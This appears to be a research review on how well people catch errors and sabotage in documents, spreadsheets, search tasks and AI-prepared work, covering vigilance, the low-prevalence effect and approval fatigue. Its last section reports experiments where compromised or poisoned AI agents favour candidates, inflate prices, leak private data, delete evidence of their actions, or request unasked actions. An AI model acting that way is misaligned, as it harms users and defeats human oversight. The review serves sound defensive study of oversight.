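Peer reviewers need to understand research methods to recognise biased randomisation, but readers can find some other errors just by comparing two numbers. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) tested whether readers noticed such errors in a published report of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The report contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true, and none had been planted. In one, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

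Cole and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies. Of the readers, 161 (62%) found none, and 82% missed even the most commonly noticed one. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a scale of heart-failure severity, which is impossible.

This rate is surprisingly low for readers who had been warned, partly because many did not follow the researchers' instructions. Only 78 (30%) later described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Others had read the results for their conclusions, as people normally read a paper. Half the participants were medical students, and among readers who recorded their time, the typical one spent about 20 minutes. More experienced readers, who had published research and spent at least the median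 time, did only slightly better, finding 11.5%.

Most of these readers did not search systematically when asked to "check this for errors", which is roughly the instruction that most people reviewing changes before a commit receive. A reader who set out to test every figure would surely have found more.

Readers also differed in what they found. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each checked 100 trial reports for discrepancies. Together they found 479, of which 62% were noticed by only one of the three. In Cole's experiment, the 260 readers found two discrepancies that the researchers had overlooked during a prolonged analysis.

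### Spreadsheets, alone and in groups

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Panko took steps to stop them from rushing. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%.

In their meetings, the groups only combined the errors that their three members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had found alone. A team could apparently get the same benefit by collecting three separate reviews and skipping the meeting.

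Three reviewers also helped less than simple arithmetic would predict. If every error were equally easy to find and the three people worked independently, all three would miss a given error only 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and the group would catch 95%. The groups caught 83%, which suggests that people tended to miss the same errors. Panko found that some types of error were especially difficult and that groups helped most with these. Still, a second and third reviewer help least with a flaw that nearly everyone overlooks, and a saboteur would look for such a flaw.

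Students who inspected the spreadsheet alone were overconfident about their results, so a manager can't judge a review by how sure the reviewer feels. The BMJ's reviewers may also have been too hopeful, since 81% of those who answered a question about the training day expected their reviews to improve.

Other spreadsheet experiments give similar catch rates. Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that people working alone caught 56% of planted errors in a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues. Qualified accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones. Panko later counted eight laboratory experiments, whose 982 participants caught 63% of the errors.

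*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared 13 professionals, mostly accountants, with 34 accounting and finance students. Participants had to correct any errors they found in a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and took less time than the students, who corrected 58%. Bishop and McDaid adapted the spreadsheet from an experiment by Howe and Simkin with 228 students, whose results appear in the last column.

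| Kind of error | Number in Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet | Professionals | Students | Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |

The first row shows how much it can matter what readers think the task is. Howe and Simkin had told their students that the spreadsheet might contain spelling mistakes. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in such mistakes, and most of the professionals considered them irrelevant. The two spreadsheets did not have the same clerical errors, so the warning may not explain the whole gap, but the two studies differ far less in the other rows.

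The professionals did worse than the students on one formula. It was supposed to give a warning when spending exceeded 70,000, a limit stated in instructions on the spreadsheet, but it used 7,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals had opened the cell exactly twice, and those who corrected it spent about 14 seconds there the first time. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't examine it thoroughly. The comparison is shaky with only 13 professionals, but the explanation is plausible, and it would also apply to a programmer who recognises a familiar line of code and moves on.

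Another formula took a figure from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it, and six more noticed the error but replaced it with another. A reviewer at a commit gate only has to stop a flaw, not repair it, so the relevant catch rate would be 11 of 13 (85%) rather than 5 of 13 (38%).

Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person opened. Across 44 participants, the share of cells opened for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for 64% of the variation in errors corrected. Because 0.3 seconds is too short to check a formula, the measure mainly separates cells a person visited from cells they never opened. People seem to have missed many of the errors because they didn't open every cell, although more capable people may also have been more thorough.

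As with code, all these percentages depend on which errors the researchers planted. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) criticises earlier experiments for choosing errors without a good classification of them or data on how common and how visible each type is. Its experiment instead used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that people had made by accident. Accidental errors are a better test of ordinary proofreading, but not of how well reviewers catch sabotage.

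### Trained readers and short texts

Radiologists did much better in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), by Gertz and colleagues. The researchers took 200 radiology reports, which describe in words what a doctor saw on a scan, and inserted 150 errors into 100 of them. They left out words or findings, added wrong ones, misspelled terms or confused left with right. To compare an AI model with human readers, they had the model and six radiologists search the same reports.

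The two senior radiologists caught an average of 89% of the errors, and the best individual caught 95%. The less senior specialists and the trainees both averaged 80%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report.

These readers had several advantages. They knew that errors were present, the texts were short, and they read such reports every day. Many of the errors also contradicted something else in the report, such as a finding placed in the left lung in one sentence and the right in another. A reader would have needed the scan to catch a report that consistently described the wrong side. The result indicates how well people can do under good conditions, but a clerk with a queue of drafts has few of these advantages.

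### Readers with no duty to check

At the other extreme, some people approve a document without thinking that checking it is their job. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service said that users would pay with their first-born child and that the company could share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The students missed these clauses in 98% of cases, and 93% accepted the terms.

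The terms would have taken an average adult about 16 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Most of them can't have read the passage that contained the error, so the study hardly tests their ability to detect one. It does show that people can click a required "agree" button without reviewing the text. The same could happen at a commit gate if people start approving changes just to get on with something else.

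*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008) describes how the philosopher P. D. Magnus inserted 36 false claims into articles about dead philosophers. Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who have no duty to check articles, corrected between a third and a half of the claims within 48 hours, after which Magnus removed the rest.

Wikipedia publishes changes first and lets people correct them afterwards, so this catch rate doesn't measure how well review before publication works. Some of the remaining claims might have been removed in the following weeks, and under review before publication, all 36 claims would have waited for a decision. Wikipedia also shows editors exactly what a change added or removed, much as a diff does for code. That probably helped, because a plausible false statement about a philosopher's life is much easier to notice and question by itself than in a long article.

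### Why the catch rates range from 2% to 95%

| Document | Readers | Asked to look for errors? | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Terms of service, absurd clauses | 543 students | No | 2% |
| Trial report, 39 natural discrepancies (Cole and colleagues) | 260 doctors, scientists and students | Yes | 5% |
| Manuscript, 8 weaknesses (Godlee and colleagues) | 221 peer reviewers | Ordinary review | 25% |
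| Manuscripts, 9 major errors each (Schroter and colleagues) | 418 to 522 peer reviewers per paper | Ordinary review, as part of a study | 29% to 33% |
| Fictitious manuscript, 10 major errors | 203 peer reviewers | Ordinary review | About 33% |
| Wikipedia articles, 36 false claims | Any editor | No | 33% to 50% in 48 hours |
| Spreadsheet, 8 errors (Panko) | 60 students | Yes | 63% alone, 83% in threes |
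| Spreadsheet, 42 errors (Bishop and McDaid) | 13 professionals, 34 students | Yes | 72% and 58% |
| Radiology reports, 150 errors | 6 radiologists | Yes | 80% to 95% |

Forewarning explains some of this range. Except for Cole's participants, every group that researchers asked to find errors caught more than half of them, and none of the groups that weren't asked clearly did. The code experiments also suggest that forewarning helps. But the documents in the upper rows were also longer or harder to judge, so the table can't show how much the warning contributed.

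Cole's readers had a warning and still found almost nothing. Length alone doesn't easily explain this, because they worked on a few tables and figures, not a whole book. The more important difference from the radiology experiment is probably how much work it takes to notice an error. A misspelled word looks wrong, and two sentences that name different lungs are only a few lines apart. When a table misstates the change between two values, the reader has to do the subtraction to notice.

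Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people proofreading text catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "live" for "love". They catch a far smaller share of grammatical errors. A planted flaw that leaves every sentence looking normal should therefore be harder to catch than a careless slip, even in a short document.

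Expertise matters less than one might expect. It raised detection rates by about 14 percentage points in Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet experiment and about nine in the radiology one, and years of spreadsheet use made no difference in Galletta's. Peer reviewers were probably the most highly qualified readers in the table after the radiologists, yet they missed at least two-thirds of the major errors. However, they had the hardest task, because they had to notice that a method was unsound or that something necessary was missing, and an omission may leave no wrong word on the page to draw attention to it.

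The documents also contained far more errors than ordinary work does. A reader who has found three or four mistakes in a spreadsheet has much more reason to keep looking than one who has approved a hundred sound letters. Experiments that varied how common phishing emails were suggest that the low-prevalence effect applies to office work too.

None of these experiments isolates the flaw that would probably be hardest for an office to catch, a plausible statement that conflicts only with a record kept elsewhere. The refund email with the wrong amount is an example, and even very careful reading of the email would not reveal the error. The closest cases are the Wikipedia claims and the spending limit in Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet. Most professionals failed to correct that limit even though the right number was in the same file. A clerk who had to open a second system to find the right number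 would probably do worse, unless the procedure required the comparison.

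## Laboratory research on attention to rare targets

A maintainer or clerk may approve hundreds of sound items before a flawed one arrives. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how such long waits affect people. Their participants watched dials, searched pictures and sorted emails rather than reviewing code, so some results apply to review work better than others.

### Watching for a signal that seldom comes

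During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators on long patrols for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as the hours passed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his clock test in 1948. As Shalev explains in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move round a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped twelve times every 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements.

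A single skip is easy to see, but people noticed fewer of them as the session went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research overview about tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

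A half-hour break restored performance completely. Other participants waited for a telephone message during the test. It came after an hour and told them to try harder, and they then noticed many more skips. The interruption probably helped more than the advice. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, a phone call or a rest could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

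Someone who reports fewer skips may have become worse at seeing them (a loss of sensitivity) or less willing to report doubtful ones (a stricter criterion). Most experiments up to the late 1970s suggested a stricter criterion. See and colleagues (1995) challenged this with a meta-analysis of 42 studies that had measured sensitivity under 138 conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first part of the session to the last by a measure of how much the scores varied. The average was 0.73, a fairly large effect, and sensitivity dropped in the great majority of conditions.

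In 2016, Thomson and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this way of calculating sensitivity. Many of the tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms from the start. If people then become more reluctant to respond, hits fall while false alarms stay near zero, and the change looks like lost sensitivity. Thomson's team asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals, and gave some of them a list that included other creatures, which are easier to confuse with the targets. *The vigilance decrement* reports that, on the targets and these confusable words, participants became more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart.

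In a conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) also attribute the decrement to shifts in criterion. The question isn't settled, partly because people may stop watching for short periods. During these lapses they produce neither hits nor false alarms, and standard measures have trouble distinguishing lapses from changes in criterion or sensitivity.

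Psychologists also disagree about the cause. Some think attention drifts because the task is so monotonous (underload theories), while others think watching is hard work that exhausts limited mental resources (overload theories). Grier (2003) argues for overload, citing studies in which people rated these seemingly easy tasks as a substantial mental burden. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, early underload theories could not explain that burden, but later versions based on mind wandering can.

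*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence that performance declines more on more demanding tasks, as overload theories predict. But in some older experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. The two theories lead to opposite conclusions about whether a team should make reviewing simpler or more stimulating. Both are compatible with taking breaks, which Mackworth's results support directly.

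### Searching for something rare

Mackworth's participants had only a moment to notice each skip, but those in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) could look at each still picture for as long as they wanted. The pictures somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

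*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible reasons why people miss rare targets. They may demand more evidence before calling something a target, or they may stop each search too early. Wolfe and colleagues at first favoured the second explanation, because searchers answered "nothing here" more and more quickly after a long run of pictures without a target.

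Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to each search 1,400 pictures for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and told them how common tools would be in each part of the session. Half the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

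| Pictures containing a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses, correction allowed | False alarms, no correction allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

Without their corrections, the second group would have missed 27% of the rarest targets, so many of the misses were hasty answers. The data do not fully support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity has no influence on errors when people can correct them. The second group's misses still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real one. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect of rarity persisted even when searchers could correct themselves.

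The last column of the table helps show what changed. For the group that could not correct its answers, the formulas give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while c rises from 0.59 to 1.37. Rarity seems to have made these people much less ready to answer "tool" without making them worse at recognising one. But each false-alarm rate is based on only about four to seven mistaken answers, and the formulas can't show whether people judged more strictly or had got used to pressing the "nothing here" key.

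Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a third explanation, which resembles the underload account of vigilance. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches they had to say whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, how common the targets were added little to their predictions. However, their analyses gave conflicting results on whether rare targets made people's minds wander more, which the explanation requires. The researchers also expect rarity to have some direct effect.

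Few laboratories can run enough searches to study targets that appear in far fewer than 1% of them, but a baggage-screening game with many players provided the data. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These were different items, so the rarest ones may also have been harder to recognise.

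### What a stricter criterion costs

Suppose a code reviewer catches 30% of planted flaws and objects to 5% of sound changes. The reviewer's sensitivity is

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12

After months in which nearly every objection has turned out to be needless, the reviewer becomes stricter about objecting, and the false-alarm rate falls to 1%. If the reviewer's ability has not changed, the new catch rate H follows from the same formula:

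z(H) = 1.12 + z(0.01) = 1.12 − 2.33 = −1.21

This lowers the reviewer's catch rate for planted flaws from 30% to about 11%, even though the reviewer is no less diligent or skilled.

Colleagues would probably welcome the change. They would face 10 needless objections per 1,000 sound patches instead of 50, and nobody would see the additional flaws getting through. A manager who judged reviewers by how often their objections proved right would rate this reviewer more highly than before.

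The 11% result holds only if sensitivity stays the same. In eye-tracking studies that Dewis and colleagues cite, people often missed rare targets because they never looked at them. A reviewer who also began to skip parts of each change would lose sensitivity, and the catch rate would be lower than 11%.

### Malicious emails

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) ran the prevalence test closest to document review. Participants did a simulated clerical job involving 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Accuracy followed a roughly logarithmic curve across the groups, so each halving of the share of attacks reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

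At a rate of 1%, each participant saw only three attacks, too few to tell much about any one person. The experiment also can't show how far the trend continues below 1%, and the rate of sabotage at most review gates in real use is presumably lower than that. But the participants were handling messages rather than looking for shapes, which makes it more likely that a clerk with a queue of drafts would behave similarly.

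Sawyer and Hancock describe what they call a prevalence paradox. An automatic filter that blocks most attacks makes the attacks that get through rarer, so the person checking for them becomes more likely to miss them. They add that someone could create this situation deliberately to weaken an opponent's staff.

A filter can still be worth having. If half of 1,000 pictures contain a target, a searcher with Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected miss rates would miss 50 of the 500 targets. If a filter reduced the share of pictures with targets to 2%, the searcher would miss a larger proportion of the targets but only about 6 in all. The paradox is most serious when the filter removes attacks that people would have caught anyway and lets through the ones they find difficult.

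### Attempts to keep searchers alert

Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and making them answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling searchers whether their answers were right. False alarms also rose, so the bursts may mainly have made searchers more willing to say a target was present.

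A company could slip known flaws into a reviewer's queue, much as SAGE showed its operators artificial aircraft. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers scattered known targets through a search task and gave feedback after each one, which led people to miss fewer rare targets. The benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared among the known ones, so it may not extend to kinds that were left out. For example, planting only SQL injections may help reviewers find SQL injections but not other flaws.

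In an experiment from *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target and missed more of whichever kind was rarer. General alertness can't explain this, because the total number of targets stayed constant. A steady supply of ordinary bugs may therefore not keep reviewers alert to rare sabotage.

Other approaches look somewhat more promising:

- People who first practise with frequent signals later detect more than those who practise with rare ones, whatever the later frequency. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies that found this, and it suggests training reviewers on batches with many flaws.
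- Giving some targets a higher reward than others improved detection of rare ones in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. When reward and frequency pointed to different targets, however, frequency had the stronger influence.
- Using two readers may work as well as planting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that test cases did not raise sensitivity above what double screening achieved.

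*Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but tend to miss some hard-to-see targets consistently. A second look is therefore more likely to catch something missed in a momentary lapse than the kind of error that Panko's spreadsheet reviewers tended to miss together.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

Many workplaces add automatic warnings to help the person doing the checking, such as a banner on emails from outside the company. People can habituate to these warnings, which means they respond less strongly after seeing them repeatedly. This can happen even when the session is short and the search is easy.

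Vance, Anderson and colleagues studied how people's responses to repeated warnings changed over days and weeks in two experiments published in 2018. In the first, people viewed security warnings over a five-day working week while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. Their attention fell with repetition and recovered at least partly between days. In the second, people installed apps on their own mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the apps' permission requests. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed. Warnings that changed in appearance held people's attention better in the first experiment, and more people heeded them in the second.

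But most people do not ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in everyday browsing. Users clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites, and about a tenth of Firefox's. When a browser could not confirm a website's identity, Firefox users clicked through a third of the warnings and Chrome users 70%.

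The differences suggest that a warning's type and design matter a great deal, although the two browsers also had different users. A warning that seldom appears and is usually justified has a good chance of stopping someone. A box that appears before every commit is neither rare nor usually justified, and the same is true of an AI agent's approval requests if they come dozens of times a day.

### Missing what nobody expects

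In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. They had put a picture of a gorilla into one of the scans, and 20 of the 24 did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. Failing to notice something in plain view while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness.

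A gorilla is a strange substitute for a planted flaw because radiologists have no reason to look for one. In similar experiments, people who are told beforehand that a gorilla might appear no longer overlook it. Wolfe (2022) distinguishes such artificial cases from incidental findings, where a radiologist is looking for signs of one disease but knows that others may be present. Similarly, most code reviewers are checking whether the new feature works but know that sabotage is possible.

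In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and for any member of certain broad categories at the same time. When the two types of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the particular objects and 23% of the items from the categories. When only a fifth of the targets came from the categories, people missed 5% of the particular objects and 37.5% of the category items. The difference disappeared only when category items were four times as common as the particular objects.

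A code reviewer has to do both kinds of search. An SQL command built from a user's text is a fairly specific target, and an experienced reviewer knows what to look for. "Anything that could harm us" is a broad category and examples are rare, both of which made people miss targets in this experiment. This may be partly why Braz and colleagues' participants found the SQL injection so much more often than the missing quantity check.

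### From dials and pictures to code review

The vigilance decrement probably matters less in code review than it did for Mackworth's participants. Anyone who looked away from the clock at the wrong moment missed the signal for good, whereas a diff stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction between watching for brief signals and examining medical images. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. Reviewers also tend to work in short sittings and can take breaks when they like. A reviewer who clears a long queue without stopping works in conditions closer to those of the clock test.

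The low-prevalence effect is more likely to carry over, because it appears when people examine still pictures at their own pace. Speed is still an important difference. Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per picture, while few reviewers approve a patch by reflex after reading it for several minutes. Reviewers can also often withdraw an approval before the change takes effect. The hasty answers that accounted for many of the laboratory misses should therefore be less common in careful code review, but they could still occur when a clerk approves short emails one after another.

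Fleck and Mitroff made a similar argument about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They cited a 2003 study in which the frequency of disease had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports, however, that later research found the effect in trained radiologists as well as airport screeners. A slower pace and professional training apparently don't remove it. This would make sense if people start to need more evidence before they object, which can happen at any speed.

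Search experiments also leave out much of what makes code review difficult. Anyone who looks properly at a search target such as a hammer will recognise it, but some of Braz and colleagues' participants knew too little to recognise that MD5 was unsafe. Making such flaws more common would not by itself give reviewers that knowledge. The low-prevalence effect should matter most for flaws that a reviewer can recognise but no longer expects.

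No experiment seems to have varied how often code reviewers meet a planted flaw. Braz and colleagues gave each participant a single change to review, so their catch rates for reviewers without a security instruction may be too high for someone who has just approved a long run of sound changes.

The time such an experiment would take is one likely reason for the gap. If each review takes ten minutes and 1% of changes are flawed, a participant needs nearly 17 hours on average to reach one flaw. A company could gather the data more easily by adding harmless flaws to its normal review queue at different rates and making sure none reached the finished program.

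## Studies of people approving work prepared by AI

A person who checks an AI system's work has often requested it. They want it finished, and they have usually seen the same system do similar jobs well. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, which can affect even the first draft someone reads. Repeated permission requests can also cause approval fatigue, in which a person gradually starts approving requests with little inspection.

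### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

Some clinics now use a language model to draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors through an online portal. A doctor reads, edits and sends each reply. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave primary-care doctors such drafts, some with planted errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians by the PcMED Project. The trade magazine Medical Economics also reports that most of the doctors missed serious errors.

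A catch rate of one-third is about the same as that of peer reviewers at medical journals, who had much longer texts to read. Gertz's radiologists, who also worked with short texts from their own field, caught at least 80% of errors on average. But finding errors was their only task. A doctor answering a patient also has to decide what to say, and a fluent draft provides an answer before the doctor has worked one out.

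Doctors who miss errors in a draft written by AI may be showing automation bias, but the missed errors alone don't prove it. They might miss just as many in a colleague's draft, or make similar errors when writing from scratch. Showing that the AI made the difference requires one of those comparisons.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. This is somewhat reassuring, but clinicians can edit a draft without catching its errors. The drafts were generally longer than replies that clinicians wrote themselves, so a doctor might well shorten one and leave a wrong dose in place. Researchers often measure how much of the text changed, which can't show whether an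 error remained.

### A programming assistant that gave bad advice

Oh and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to sabotage. They had developers write security-related code with an assistant that suggested insecure solutions because of poisoned training data (examples an attacker has tampered with). These developers were more likely to produce insecure code than those who used a simpler completion tool or no tool. This is better evidence of automation bias than a count of missed errors, because the group without a tool shows what developers would have written unaided.

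In 2023, AI assistants mostly suggested code snippets for developers to paste in. Current AI agents carry out whole tasks using tools such as an email account or a command line, and the person may see only a result or a request for permission. More recent experiments have therefore measured whether people notice that an agent is working against them and which of its requests they approve.

### Agents that work against their users

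Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, asked 303 people to work with an agent on everyday and professional tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email and finding a suitable software library. They wrote nine scenarios and gave each participant three. In every scenario they had compromised the agent through the material it read, its memory or one of its tools. Depending on the scenario, the agent might favour a particular candidate, inflate a price or leak private information.

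Most participants were experienced with AI, and about half used language models every day. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job. Before starting, 76% said they often checked AI output, and 75% were confident they could spot problems with it.

After the tasks, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" as having perceived the attack, and anyone who also correctly described how the agent had gone wrong as having identified it. Among people who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it.

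A reviewer can stop an attack without understanding it, for example by refusing to send a draft that seems odd, so the 8.6% figure is more relevant to a commit gate than the 2.7%. But it isn't a catch rate, because participants were asked after the work was finished, and those who answered "unsure" may have accepted the agent's result anyway. Every scenario also contained an attack, so it is unknown how often participants would have been suspicious when there was none.

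The paper describes these percentages as shares of participants, but they fit its other numbers only as shares of attacks. The notice group had 183 people with three attacks each, or 549 attacks, and 8.6% of those is 47. By this count, participants perceived 128 of 909 attacks (14.1%) across the experiment. The paper elsewhere lists 85 people (28%) who perceived an attack, which fits if that figure counts everyone who noticed at least one of their three.

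We can learn little about people's attention from some of the misses. In one scenario, the agent deleted the evidence of what it had done, and someone who reads only the agent's output can't notice what the agent removed from it.

### Warnings and expertise

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. Some participants saw the general notice once, some saw a small reminder beside every response, and some had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious.

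| Warning | People | Attacks perceived |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notice at the start | 183 | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% |

The notice had little effect, which is unsurprising because only 24% of people noticed it. The difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance. Both did clearly better than the notice, but the groups may not have been comparable. The paper describes random assignment to three groups of about 100 people, but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

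The alert also appeared when there was an attack to find, an advantage few commit gates have. Participants still did not notice three-quarters of the attacks.

How much the alert helped depended on the task. For a web search, people perceived 9.8% of attacks with the notice and 50% with the alert, and for a cover letter, 6.3% and 40%. The increase was smaller for travel planning, from 7.9% to 15%, and for email, from 9.3% to 15%. About 20 people did each task with the alert, so each task's figures are rough. Li and colleagues think the alert helped most where checking was easy. A person can look over a cover letter in a minute, but checking a travel price means finding the real one elsewhere. The document experiments are consistent with this, since readers caught far fewer errors when noticing one required a calculation or a second source.

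Warnings also had an unwelcome side effect on participants who perceived no attack. Their trust in the agent increased more often if they had received the reminder or the alert. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". A gate could have the same effect if people take it as a sign that somebody has made the system safe.

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals do worse than other people. With the notice, professionals perceived 6.8% of attacks and the others 9.6%, and professionals also did worse with both stronger warnings. Over the whole experiment, the rates were about 12% and 15%, a difference small enough to be chance. The data don't show that expertise is harmful, but they give no sign that it helped. Braz and colleagues found much the same when they compared code reviewers by years of professional experience.

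Participants' accounts of their own habits were no better at predicting whether they would perceive an attack. Those who said they often checked AI output perceived 8.3% of attacks, and those who said they seldom did perceived 8.2%. Participants who had little trust in the agent's answers during the task perceived 23% of attacks, while the rest perceived 7%. Low trust may be a result of catching the attack rather than the reason for it, because people naturally trust an answer less once they notice something wrong with it.

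### Requests that go beyond the task

An agent can openly ask for permission to do something nobody wanted, whereas a compromised agent may hide what it is doing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied such requests with people who had no software background. They supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of email, travel arrangements and errands. It proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond anything the user had asked for.

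One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 94.1% of the required actions but also approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40.3%).

| Action nobody had asked for | Approved by |
|---|---:|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) |
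| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) |

Each request described in plain language what the assistant wanted to do, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, so an approval doesn't always mean the person failed to notice something. Someone with a flight to catch may be happy for an assistant to call the airport, and buying travel insurance for $12 does little harm. The approval rate for the six actions other than the phone call is 32%.

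The participants refused about 6% of the required actions and 60% of the unrequested ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, so they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well. They took about 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

But some approvals are hard to explain as informed choices. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. Yan looked at the later decisions of a second group, whose members also set their own rules. In 56 cases, an assistant asked one of them for permission to do something they had earlier said it should never do, and they approved 24 of those requests. They may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, or stopped thinking about the principle when faced with a specific, reasonable-looking request.

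The second group had 35 people, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant asked. When it did, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions (67%). Including actions that their rules blocked or allowed automatically, the group's rate of stopping unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95% interval 8 to 32).

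Yan added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment ended, but the difference was similar in the original random sample. The experiment can't show why the difference arose, but perhaps people who had set up rules felt the important protection was already in place. Both groups gave high ratings of control, so the people with weaker protection did not feel less safe.

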